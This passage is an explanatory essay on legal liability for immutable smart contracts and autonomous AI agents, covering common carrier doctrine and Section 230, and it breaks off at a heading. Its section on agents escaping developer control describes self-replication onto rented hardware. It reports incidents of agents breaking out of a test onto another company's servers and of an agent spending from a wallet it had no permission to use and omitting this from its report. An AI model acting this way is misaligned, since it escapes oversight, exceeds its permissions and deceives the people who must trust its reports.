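# Liability for autonomous and immutable code, and what the precedents mean for developers of AI agents

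## Code that nobody controls, and the legal question it raises

When a computer program runs without an operator and its makers can no longer change it or switch it off, it is unclear who is legally responsible for the harm it causes. This became a practical question with blockchains, which can keep a program running for as long as the network survives. The question involves several branches of law, and courts, prosecutors and regulators have already had to answer parts of it. It now also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code or making payments, with little human direction. The developer makes the agent, the deployer puts it into operation, and the user gives it a task, though one person can fill all three roles. Lawyers usually begin by asking which of them had control when the harm happened, but some programs are not under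 anyone's control.

### How a program becomes immutable

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers keep synchronized, so that no single owner can rewrite it. People hold cryptocurrency on it in wallets, and anyone who has a wallet's private key, a secret that works like a password, can spend the wallet's funds. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that has its own account but no private key. It runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction, and despite the name, it is often not a legal contract.

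In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the federal appeals judge Don Willett (2024) explains how programs work on Ethereum, a blockchain built to run them. A developer uploads a program, and the network assigns it a public address. Any user can then run it by sending a transaction to that address and paying a fee. The developer has no special privileges unless the code grants them.

Deployed programs often have an admin key, a credential that lets its holder change, pause or upgrade them. *Upgrading smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's own documentation, explains how this is possible on a ledger nobody can rewrite. The developer deploys two contracts, a proxy that users deal with and a separate contract containing the working logic. The proxy stores users' balances and the address of the logic contract, and every call to the proxy runs whatever logic is at that address. To upgrade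 the program, the key holder deploys a new logic contract and points the proxy to it, while users keep dealing with the same proxy. Some projects spread this power by requiring several keys at once or a vote by the token holders of a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) that governs the protocol. Others add a timelock, a delay that gives users time to leave before a change takes effect.

Retained control is any power a developer keeps after release to change, pause, block or withdraw the system. It used to be the norm for ERC20 tokens, the standard type on Ethereum. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (Ivanov, Guo and Yan, 2021) analysed 84,062 Ethereum contracts and classed nearly 58% of them as ERC20 tokens under an owner's control, which was almost 90% of all ERC20 tokens. Their owners could, for example, censor particular users, create or destroy balances, or insert new code.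 The count is five years old and is weak evidence about trading or lending services, but it is a good reason to check who holds the keys before believing that a project is decentralized.

To make the code immutable, the developer gives up the key, typically by reassigning the admin power to nobody. The program keeps running as before, but nobody can alter or remove it. Willett stresses that this step is irreversible. The developers of Tornado Cash, a mixer (a program that pools cryptocurrency to hide the link between sender and recipient), irreversibly gave up control of its pools in a public ceremony in 2020. Once the key is gone, the only remedy left is to change the blockchain itself. Hu and Fangting (2026) recall in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that halting one contract, The DAO, took a disputed split of the whole Ethereum network in 2016.

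Even if a smart contract is immutable, the software people use to reach it can be changed. For most people, that software is a front end, a website or app running on ordinary servers that somebody controls. Closing the front end stops users who depend on it, but not those who know how to call the contract directly.

### How an AI agent passes beyond its developer's control

People call both smart contracts and AI agents autonomous, but in different senses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) separates "intelligence autonomy", which is acting on perception and learning instead of fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Smart contracts have execution autonomy. Current AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but an administrator can usually shut down the server they run on. A crypto wallet lets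 an agent pay for things without asking a human each time, but it does not make the server harder to shut down.

Developers most often lose control of a model through an open-weight release, which is routine practice. They publish the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and anyone who downloads them can run copies that the developer cannot control or recall. But every running copy is on a machine that somebody owns or rents, so each copy has a deployer, even when nobody could find all the deployers.

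Running an agent on infrastructure that nobody can order to stop is harder, because blockchains are far too slow to run a large language model. Builders therefore combine them with sealed hardware called a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. An agent inside one can generate its own keys, which its deployer cannot extract or use to sign in its place. Spore.fun, a project that launched in 2024, runs language-model agents in this way. Hu and Fangting describe them as holding their own wallets and social media accounts, issuing tokens to pay their costs, and breeding successor agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, calls such agents systems that no human can reach in and stop. That seems too strong, because sealed hardware protects an agent's secrets but doesn't prevent anyone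 from switching off the machine. To keep running, the agent would have to be able to move to other machines. According to the same paper, networks now sell computing to any buyer, even a smart contract, without requiring an account or a company's consent.

What immutability leaves open is clearest in a much smaller system. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent on a test network of the Solana blockchain with a neural network of just 416 weights, where a language model has billions. On 2 August 2026 Suzuki irreversibly set the authority to upgrade its programs to "none", so nobody can now change the on-chain rules it runs by. The agent still halts if any one of four supports fails:

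- the blockchain has to keep producing blocks;
- the agent's account has to contain money;
- an ordinary computer, off the chain, has to calculate each step and prove the calculation correct;
- the holder of a designated key has to sign the data the agent receives.

An agent can have rules that nobody can change and still be under someone's control. Suzuki, as operator, controls both the computer and the signing key, and can stop the agent at any time. The paper also describes what would remove this control: giving the agent its own income, sharing custody of its key among many hosts, and replacing the single signer with a committee. For that reason, Suzuki treats the control as essential to safety.

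*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, with no ongoing human participation. The paper describes four levels of progress toward such a system. At level 1, a sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by revoking its credentials. At level 2, the agent's expected revenue covers its operating costs, E[R] ≥ C, where C is the total cost of model use, tools, cloud hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. The company hosting it can still shut it down. At level 3, the agent rents new machines and copies itself onto them, and it survives as long as new copies start faster than others take them down. At level 4, it also rewrites its own strategies and code as conditions change, and the developer can "launch and detach".

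Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. Some components did exist, since some sellers of AI models and cloud computing accept cryptocurrency, and a few agents had raised money, mostly by issuing novelty tokens. Qu and colleagues argued that agents could not yet earn a steady living, partly because leading agents completed about 2.5% of the freelance projects in a 2025 test. That result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. In August, Allen and colleagues still judged that agents could not copy themselves onto outside infrastructure, chiefly because they had trouble with identity checks, but this judgement also rests on tests of older models. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and ran code on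 the servers of another company, Hugging Face. As far as the report shows, they did not set up a lasting copy of themselves there, but agents that break into a server do not need to pass an identity check.

More ambitious schemes are still only proposals. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes an architecture in which agents rent hardware with their own earnings, but concedes that today's agents depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) notes that authorities can still act through exchanges that convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money and firms that hold customers' keys, although these checks vary greatly in strictness.

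Finally, an agent can outlast the person in charge of it. The owner may die, lose the keys, or belong to a DAO whose members have stopped voting. Hu and Fangting observe that nothing on a blockchain records this change. An agent with funds keeps trading, and one that runs out freezes until anyone adds funds to its wallet, perhaps decades later. The technology for this exists, but they describe ownerless agents as a future possibility. Their remedy is an openly fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir.

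### What an agent adds to a smart contract

A fixed smart contract always does the same thing when given the same input and ledger state, and anyone who can read the code can work out beforehand what it will do. An AI agent, by contrast, receives a goal and chooses the steps, so its developer may have written every line of the surrounding software without having chosen the act that caused the harm.

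A smart contract on Ethereum can't run until a transaction reaches it, so an outside account triggers everything it does. An AI agent, by contrast, can run in a loop, checking prices or messages, and act without being asked.

Harm from an AI agent is also harder to foresee than harm from a smart contract. Smart contracts do surprise their developers, sometimes ruinously, but the flaw is there in the published code. Publishing an agent's weights gives far less warning. Allen and colleagues point out that no generally effective method exists for finding hidden behaviour in a model, even with access to its weights. Marino and Juels trace harm by agents to error, misuse by bad actors, and misalignment, in which the system pursues something other than what people intended. In an example from Qu and colleagues, nobody acts with malice, but an agent tasked with earning steadily may discover that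 illegal work pays better.

A smart contract without an admin key therefore has fixed behaviour, but an agent with frozen weights still responds to whatever it encounters. Suzuki says that harmful but valid inputs could shape the later conduct of even the 416-weight version. A developer who makes an agent unalterable gives up the power to correct it without gaining any assurance about what it will do.

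### Kinds of liability, and the timing of conduct

Legal systems do not currently treat an AI system as a person that anyone can sue or punish, so responsibility falls on humans or companies, or on nobody. That liability can be civil, criminal or regulatory. In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for compensation, and in most American cases must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, normally including a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or intent, and the penalty can be prison. Regulatory liability comes from breaking rules that an agency enforces, for instance by running a financial business without registering it. The agency can seek fines, bans or orders to stop, often without having to identify a victim. The same events can lead to more than one kind of liability, as when the US Treasury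 put Tornado Cash under sanctions and prosecutors charged its developers.

It also matters when the developer acted. Before release, the developer chooses the agent's goal, trains and tests it, and either builds in a way to pause it or does not. At release, the developer decides whether to publish or launch it, to whom and with what warnings, and perhaps whether to destroy the keys. Afterwards, the developer may run a website, collect fees, advertise, or ignore complaints. Losing control limits what the developer can do after release, but it does not change the earlier choices, including the choice to give up the keys, which the developer made while still in full control.

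### A trading agent in three versions

Suppose a developer builds an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency from its own wallet. In each version below, the developer cannot change or stop the agent once it is running.

| Version | What the developer does | Who starts the agent | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Launches the agent and runs a website through which most users reach it | The developer | The website, its fees, and the power to turn users away there |
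| B | Publishes the code and weights, and nothing else | Someone who downloads them | Nothing |
| C | Funds and starts the agent, then destroys the keys | The developer | Nothing |

Version B is an ordinary open-weight release. Version C is close to Suzuki's agent, but without the control its operator still had. Version A is probably the most likely commercially, since Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that keep paying the developer to appear before those in which the agent keeps everything it earns.

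Two things then go wrong. In harm (i), a user who has stolen some money tells the agent to move it, and the agent does. In harm (ii), the agent takes money from a stranger's account on its own initiative, to fund its trading. The developer wanted neither and learns of both afterwards. A human thief chose harm (i), whether or not anyone can identify the person, but nobody chose harm (ii).

Something like harm (ii) has happened on a small scale. Grigera Naón reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model, working on a crypto trading app, paid fees from a test wallet it had no permission to use and left the spending out of its final report. The tokens had little real value. OpenAI discovered this in an audit three months later and added protections against a repeat. The developer in version C would have had no way to add such protections.

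## Carrying for others: common carrier doctrine

A developer whose code serves everyone can claim to be like a telephone company, which is not liable for frauds its customers plan over the phone. The comparison draws on the law of common carriers, businesses that offer to carry goods, passengers or messages for anyone willing to pay. Justice Clarence Thomas (2021), in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia Univ*, quotes an 1850 English ruling that a common carrier is someone who "holds himself out to carry goods for everyone as a business".

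A common carrier must serve all customers alike, and special rules govern its liability for harm. These rules are much stricter than ordinary negligence law for goods, but more lenient for messages. A developer who claims to be a carrier is asking for the more lenient message rule.

### Why goods and messages have different rules

The rule for goods goes back to *Coggs v. Bernard*, an English case of 1703. According to Quimbee's case summary, William Bernard had promised to move several barrels of brandy between cellars for free, and carelessly spilled some. Bernard was not a common carrier, but Chief Justice Holt used the case to set out the duties of people who take charge of someone else's goods. Oliver Wendell Holmes explains in *The Bailee at Common Law* that English law had earlier made all such people pay even for thefts they could not have prevented. Holt relaxed that rule for most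 of them but kept it for common carriers. His reason, quoted in *Common Carrier's Duty To Transport Goods Safely*, was that carriers could otherwise ruin their customers by "combining with thieves" too secretly to be discovered.

In *Forward v. Pittard* (1785), a carrier had to pay for a customer's goods destroyed by a fire that broke out nearby, even though the carrier was not at fault. The rule excused carriers only for an act of God, such as lightning, or an attack by the king's enemies.

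This rule did not apply to telegraph companies. In *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a coded telegram from Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, to an agent in Kansas. The company's operators changed "bay", the code for "I have bought", to "buy", a difference of one dot in Morse code. The agent bought about 300,000 pounds of wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000. The Court held that Primrose could recover no more than the $1.15 the telegram had cost. The telegram form offered to have the message repeated back for an extra half of the price, but Primrose had not paid for this.

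The Court said that telegraph companies must serve everyone without discrimination but "are not common carriers". A carrier of goods physically holds them, can ask what they are worth and charge accordingly, and has opportunities to steal them. A telegraph company handles only messages, which have no value of their own and can't be embezzled. Often only the sender knows how much depends on a message. *The Legal Character Of A Company Working A Telegraph* quotes a court that gave another reason, which is that a goods carrier sees damage the moment it happens, while a telegraph company may not know what has gone wrong along its lines. Telegraph companies were still liable for their own negligence, but a reasonable contract could limit the damages.

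### Responsibility for what customers send

*Primrose* was about a garbled message, but developers of neutral code need protection from responsibility for a message that arrives exactly as a wrongdoer intended.

The leading case began in 1969, when Donald Jackson urged radio listeners in Buffalo to call two telephone numbers. Callers heard recorded accusations against a bishop, Leroy Anderson, played on a machine that Jackson rented from the New York Telephone Company. Anderson complained, and a manager listened to the recording, but the messages continued. In 1974 New York's highest court rejected Anderson's defamation claim against the company, adopting Justice G. Robert Witmer's dissent from the lower court's decision in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co*. Witmer reasoned that telegraph employees publish a message because they pass it from hand to hand, whereas a telephone caller speaks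 directly to the listener. The telephone company had not helped to prepare the message, exercised discretion over its communication or taken responsibility for it. Concurring in *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co* (1974), Judge Gabrielli compared the company to IBM, which would not be liable for a libel that a customer typed on a rented typewriter, even if IBM knew about it.

The same court applied this reasoning to the internet 25 years later. An impostor had opened accounts with Prodigy, an internet provider, in the name of a teenage Boy Scout, then emailed a threat to a scoutmaster and posted vulgar messages on a bulletin board. In *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.*, Judge Rosenblatt (1999) called the provider "merely a conduit" for the email. Prodigy had reserved the right to screen its bulletin boards, but Rosenblatt held that using that power on some messages would not make it the publisher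 of the millions it left alone. A developer can therefore make the conduit argument without destroying the keys, since a service can retain control and still be passive about a particular message. Rosenblatt also refused to hold Prodigy negligent for failing to check its customers' identities, because that would make providers liable for what countless wrongdoers did to countless victims.

Other courts have given intermediaries less protection. In 1999, an English judge held that a provider redistributing postings from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, was the publisher of those postings at common law, according to a digest entry on *Anderson v New York Telephone Co*.

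Even in New York, a carrier's knowledge could matter. Gabrielli thought notice irrelevant because the telephone company had published nothing. Witmer added that even if it had, it would have a qualified privilege, which the injured person can defeat by proving certain facts. The company could transmit even a message it knew to be defamatory, unless the sender had no legal privilege to send it and the company's agent knew, or had reason to know, that this was so. Anderson's complaints did not prove that much. One of Witmer's reasons was that the sender could sue the company if it cut the line, and the victim could sue if it did not.

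These cases protect carriers from defamation claims, which depend on publishing a statement. Moving stolen money is a different kind of wrong, so a court could extend the conduit argument to it only by analogy. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar analogy to phone and internet companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about assisting terrorists.

### The power to disconnect

The law has also assumed that a carrier can cut a customer off. Under section 1084(d) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, still in force in July 2026, a carrier must end or refuse service, after reasonable notice to the customer, when a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using, or will use, its facilities for illegal gambling across state lines. The carrier is not liable for complying. The opinion in *At & T Corp. v. Coeur D'Alene Tribe* treats this as an exception to a telephone company's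 general duty to provide service on reasonable request. Three federal judges heard a constitutional challenge to the provision in *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co* (1963), which Witmer later cited for a customer's right to due process before losing telephone service.

The provision covers only carriers regulated by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), so it does not bind someone who publishes a smart contract. But it shows how Congress reconciled a duty to serve everyone with the need to stop crime. The carrier does not have to judge its customers, but it must act on an official notice. Nobody could carry out such a notice against immutable code, and an official could at most have the front end closed.

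In *Anderson*, the lower court's majority worried about libellous recordings that would keep playing after the people who made them had died or become mentally ill. Witmer replied that a customer's contract for telephone service would end with the customer's death or incompetency. That answer fails for a smart contract, which runs without any subscriber whose service could lapse.

### Digital services as common carriers

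Recent arguments about carriers have mostly been about the duty to serve. In the 2021 concurrence, Thomas saw a "fair argument" that some digital platforms are similar enough to common carriers for legislatures to limit their right to exclude users. Governments had sometimes given carriers favours, including immunity from certain lawsuits, in return for such limits. Thomas objected that Congress had given platforms immunity through Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what users post, without requiring them to treat users equally in return.

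The concurrence did not bind any court. Eugene Volokh's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) did not read it as claiming that platforms are generally carriers already. The concurrence also gives little help to the developer of a decentralized protocol. Thomas contrasts platforms run by one or two people with email, which no small group controls (full opinion reprinted in Ricochet's *Justice Thomas Concurs, Slams Big Tech*). Concentrated private power was a large part of the case for regulating platforms, and a program that nobody controls does not raise that concern.

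The Supreme Court left the issue open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it returned disputes over Florida and Texas platform laws to the lower courts. But the majority said that a platform makes its own expressive choices when it selects and arranges posts in a feed, which makes such a feed hard to describe as a mere conduit.

In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's attempt to regulate broadband providers as common carriers. Under the federal statute, a carrier offers "telecommunications", which means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An "information service" offers capabilities such as generating, storing, transforming, processing or retrieving information. The court classified broadband as an information service because it lets customers retrieve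 data stored elsewhere. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported that state net neutrality laws stayed in effect.

If an ordinary internet connection is not common carriage under this statute, a smart contract or an AI agent is very unlikely to be. That does not settle the liability question, because Rosenblatt protected Prodigy as a conduit under New York's common law without first finding that it was a common carrier under federal law.

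### Whether neutral code is a carrier

The argument for treating neutral code as a carrier has three factual premises:

- the code serves everyone on the same terms;
- it does not select what users send through it;
- it only transmits.

The developer concludes from these three claims that only users should be responsible for what they send. Even if all three are true, the developer still has to show that the telephone cases apply. Those cases protected the company that ran the network, and the developer of a program may not be running anything.

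A blockchain validator is a computer that checks transactions and adds them to the ledger in batches called blocks. Its operator has a fairly good conduit argument, since users write the transactions and the operator usually knows nothing about their purpose. But the validator proposing a block can choose which transactions to include and in what order. It also runs the smart contracts that those transactions call, so it processes data as well as transmitting it. *Lunney* suggests that an operator who could select transactions but doesn't exercise that power over a given one could still be a conduit for it. After an official notice, an operator could leave out transactions from a particular address, although other validators might include them.

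An immutable mixer meets the first two conditions better than any telephone company, because it cannot refuse anyone or prefer one deposit to another. It less clearly meets the condition that it only transmits, since it exists to hide where the money came from. A mixer also holds funds, and most of the reasons for leniency in *Primrose* do not apply to funds, because cryptocurrency has a market price and thieves can take it. But Holt's fear that carriers would collude with thieves makes little sense when nobody has a key to the pool. The developer is arguably closer to the maker of Gabrielli's typewriter than to the telephone company, having supplied equipment and left others to use it.

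Whether the AI trading agent resembles a conduit depends on the harm. In harm (i), where a user has the agent move stolen money, it is close to a conduit if it follows exact instructions about the amount and destination. If the user says only "move this somewhere safe" and the agent picks the route, it exercises the kind of discretion that Witmer found the telephone company lacked. The conduit argument does not fit harm (ii). No customer asked the agent to take a stranger's money, so there was no customer's message to carry. The typewriter comparison might help the developer in version B, who only published the code and weights, against a claim over harm (i). It is much weaker for harm (ii), because a typewriter does not write libels by itself.

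### What carrier status would cost a developer

Carrier status would impose duties on the developer in version A, who runs a website and collects fees. The Sixth Circuit notes that federal law requires common carriers to charge just and reasonable rates without discrimination, let other carriers connect to their networks, and contribute to a universal service fund. A developer under a similar duty could not turn users away from the website merely because they seemed risky. Gabrielli describes the telephone company's duty as covering any legal use, so the developer could probably still refuse a known thief, but might have to justify the refusal.

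Carrier status would not excuse the developer's own carelessness either. *Primrose* let a telegraph company limit what it owed a sender who had accepted its terms, but the stranger who loses money in harm (ii) has accepted no terms. If a court treated cryptocurrency in the developer's care as goods, the developer might have to repay users even after a theft that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

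In versions B and C, the developer could not perform a carrier's duties even if a court imposed them, because the developer runs no service, sets no prices and cannot disconnect anyone. If immunity is part of a bargain, as Thomas describes it, these developers have nothing to offer in return.

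## Publishing what others say: Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 230), which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services without the duties that a developer must accept in return for protection as a carrier. To use it, a developer has to show that the claim is about publishing and that the information came from somebody else. Both are hard to show for an AI agent, because it writes its own text and also takes actions.

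### The statute and its exceptions

Section 230 grew out of a case against Prodigy, the provider that later won *Lunney*. At common law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for the falsehoods it prints, while a distributor such as a newsstand is liable only if it knew what it was selling. EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026), which argues for a narrow reading of Section 230, describes how courts applied this distinction to the early internet. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe as a distributor because it did not edit what users posted. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it enforced content rules on its bulletin boards. Prodigy would have been safer if it had removed nothing, so Congress wrote Section 230 to let services delete offensive posts without becoming liable for the posts they missed.

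The main rule, subsection (c)(1), is a single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*. A defendant has to satisfy all three parts of it:

- "No provider or user of an interactive computer service": the statute defines such a service broadly, as a system or software that gives multiple users access to a computer server.
- "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker": the claim has to depend on the defendant's role in publishing something.
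- "of any information provided by another information content provider": this means anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A defendant who helped to create it is therefore a provider too, and loses the protection.

The developer in version A, who runs a website, almost certainly provides an interactive computer service. The developer in version B published only code and weights, which people may run on their own machines without connecting to any shared server. In version C, the developer would have to argue that the blockchain is the server and that launching a program on it counts as providing a service.

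Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and a 2018 amendment added exceptions for some sex-trafficking cases. A developer facing federal money-laundering charges therefore cannot rely on Section 230. The statute has no general exception for state criminal law.

### What counts as publishing

In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ads, received death threats and complained to AOL, but more posts appeared. A federal appeals court rejected his negligence claim in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which Holmes (2021) calls influential in *Section 230*. The court held that Section 230 bars suits over a publisher's traditional decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter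 content. AOL's knowledge of the posts made no difference, because a service that became liable once notified would have a strong incentive to delete anything people complained about. This protection is broader than in the telephone cases, in which Witmer thought a carrier's knowledge could matter.

Later courts have narrowed what counts as a publishing claim. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asks where the legal duty behind a claim comes from and whether that duty forces the defendant to monitor what others post. The Northern District of California set out these two questions in *In re Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025). It read recent decisions as applying Section 230 if the duty comes from publishing or if monitoring is the only way to comply. EPIC argues that Section 230 applies only if both conditions are met.

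A promise can create a duty separate from publishing, so Section 230 may not bar a claim for breaking it. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue Yahoo for breaking an alleged promise to remove fake profiles of her, although Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had handled the removal carelessly. If the website in version A carries a promise to block stolen funds, its developer could be liable for breaking that promise.

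Claims about product design can also fall outside Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash alleged that a Snapchat filter showing the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because the claim treated Snap as a product designer, and Snap could have met its duty without changing anything its users posted. The same court has rejected design claims about features whose function is to publish content or connect users, as in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025).

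This boundary is still disputed. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that Section 230 defeats a young woman's claim over the platforms' design because she was addicted to what other people had posted. That argument has no obvious equivalent when an agent takes a stranger's money, since the harm does not come from anything a third party posted.

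### Whose information it is

Roommates.com, a site for finding people to share a home, made its users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect these parts of the site. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) explains that the site had materially contributed to what was allegedly illegal about the profiles by requiring discriminatory answers. The site kept its protection for a blank comments box, which did not tell users what to write. Courts call such features neutral tools.

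In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit went further and treated TikTok's recommendation of a video as the company's own speech rather than information provided by another. TikTok's feed had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died attempting the challenge. The court followed the Supreme Court's reasoning about feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice*. It suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

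Federal courts in California still treat recommendation as publishing. In *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026), people sued over fraudulent investment advertisements that Meta's algorithms had promoted. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the claim because only the scammers had chosen the illegal content. Under *Suddeth*, a developer could probably let its agent choose which of other people's messages to pass on without losing Section 230 protection, but under *Anderson* that choice alone could be enough to lose it.

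### Whether Section 230 covers AI output

The Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos, in February 2023. During the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can now generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting existing content. GZERO Media took this to suggest that Section 230 would not protect chatbots. The Court later resolved the case without interpreting Section 230, so the remark has no legal force. But Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it does not protect a service that helps create content, according to Reason.

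The lawyer Jess Miers argued the opposite in 2023, on the grounds that a chatbot writes nothing until a user prompts it and builds its answers from text that other people wrote. An article in the Daily Journal replies that this "remix" argument should fail if the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that people also speak by rearranging words and phrases they have met before. By the remix argument's reasoning, no human author would be responsible for a libel. The point about prompts is more persuasive when the user supplies the falsehood and the model only improves the wording.

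*Bouck v. Meta*, which Seeborg decided on the same day as *Suddeth*, weakens even that version. Scammers had used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to promote a Chinese penny stock. Investors who lost money alleged that Meta's AI tool, which produces variations on an advertiser's message, had generated some of the text and images. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the claims without the scammers' prompting. But he held that, on the facts alleged, the language was "still the creation of Meta", so Section 230 did not end the case.

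The investors still lost. According to Goldman, Meta argued that if, as the investors claimed, it had made false statements that led people to buy shares, this was in substance a securities case, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law. Seeborg dismissed it in June 2026, and another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. *Bouck* is therefore a preliminary district court ruling in a case that failed, though it is still among the most direct judicial statements on the issue. Using AI does not by itself remove Section 230's protection. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, points to *Ryan v. X* (2024), in which the same federal district court applied Section 230 to a platform that used AI to moderate posts.

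AI companies have mostly avoided asking courts to decide whether Section 230 covers what their models write. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner notes that the section has not played a central role in tort suits against AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance the industry from it in Senate testimony in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the avoidance is tactical, because a company that can win on other grounds has little to gain from risking a bad precedent.

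OpenAI won on other grounds in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia defamation case. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken its output as fact. It also found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce invented answers showed it had not been negligent.

In *Starbuck v. Google* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over 22 statements by Google's AI, including false accusations of sexual assault. Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, but argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people or actual malice. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck had written twice to Google's legal department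 before the statements at issue. Adams thought it possible that the responsible employees knew of the falsehoods and took no action "even while they could do so".

The developers in versions B and C could not do so, so a complaint they receive after release cannot show that they ignored a chance to correct the agent. What they knew before release could still count against them. They would also find it harder than OpenAI did to rely on warnings. The reader in *Walters* was using ChatGPT and had seen its warnings, but a stranger who receives an agent's message may not know that a machine wrote it.

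Starbuck also alleges that the chatbot generated statements that Google had deliberately biased it. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before seeing evidence. If other judges take the same view, plaintiffs could use an agent's output about how it was built as part of their case against its developer.

Courts outside the United States do not apply Section 230. In 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and held the company directly responsible. American courts may have to address more directly whether AI output is a company's own content in suits over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026)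 describes one suit brought by three teenagers.

Even a developer with a good Section 230 defence may now have to spend longer in court. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the section is a defence to liability and does not give immunity from suit. Techdirt, which strongly criticized the ruling, argues that the section's main value was ending weak cases at the earliest stage.

### Proposals to change the section

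Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 would have excluded generative AI from the section's immunity (Fortune, 2025), but Congress did not pass it. In December 2025, senators led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin proposed a bill that would repeal all of Section 230 two years after becoming law. The section was still in the federal code in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *§230 Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material*.

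A draft from Senator Warner's office would remove the protection where a provider had accepted payment to make speech available, or had created or funded any of that speech. The developer in version A, who collects fees, might lose protection even for messages that users wrote. The draft would also replace the word "information" with "speech", which would make it even harder to argue that Section 230 covers a payment.

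### An agent that forwards or writes a message

Suppose a user of the trading agent writes that a rival trader is a fraud, and the agent forwards the message unchanged to a chat group. Section 230 probably protects the developer in version A, because the user wrote the whole message. The section covers users of a service as well as providers. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a person who had reposted someone else's article.

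Section 230 does not always protect someone who forwards another person's message. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), an editor sent a handyman's email to a mailing list, and the handyman said he had never meant it for publication. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 applied only if a reasonable person in the editor's position would have thought the handyman meant the email to be published. Section 230 might therefore not cover an agent that found a private message and published it on its own initiative.

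If the agent composes the accusation itself, the developer is unlikely to have a defence under Section 230. Villanueva compares this to *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which a company allegedly introduced errors while processing public records it had collected. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar claims over those errors. An agent that writes a false summary of ten accurate posts about a trader introduces an error in much the same way.

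In Version B, someone else deployed the agent, so the developer could also argue that the deployer is the "other" provider who supplied the words. But the developer trained the model that produced them, and the statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing content as a provider of it. The developer would also have to show that publishing the weights amounted to providing an interactive computer service. Even if Section 230 did not protect the developer, the victim would still have to prove the elements of defamation, including fault.

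### An agent that moves money

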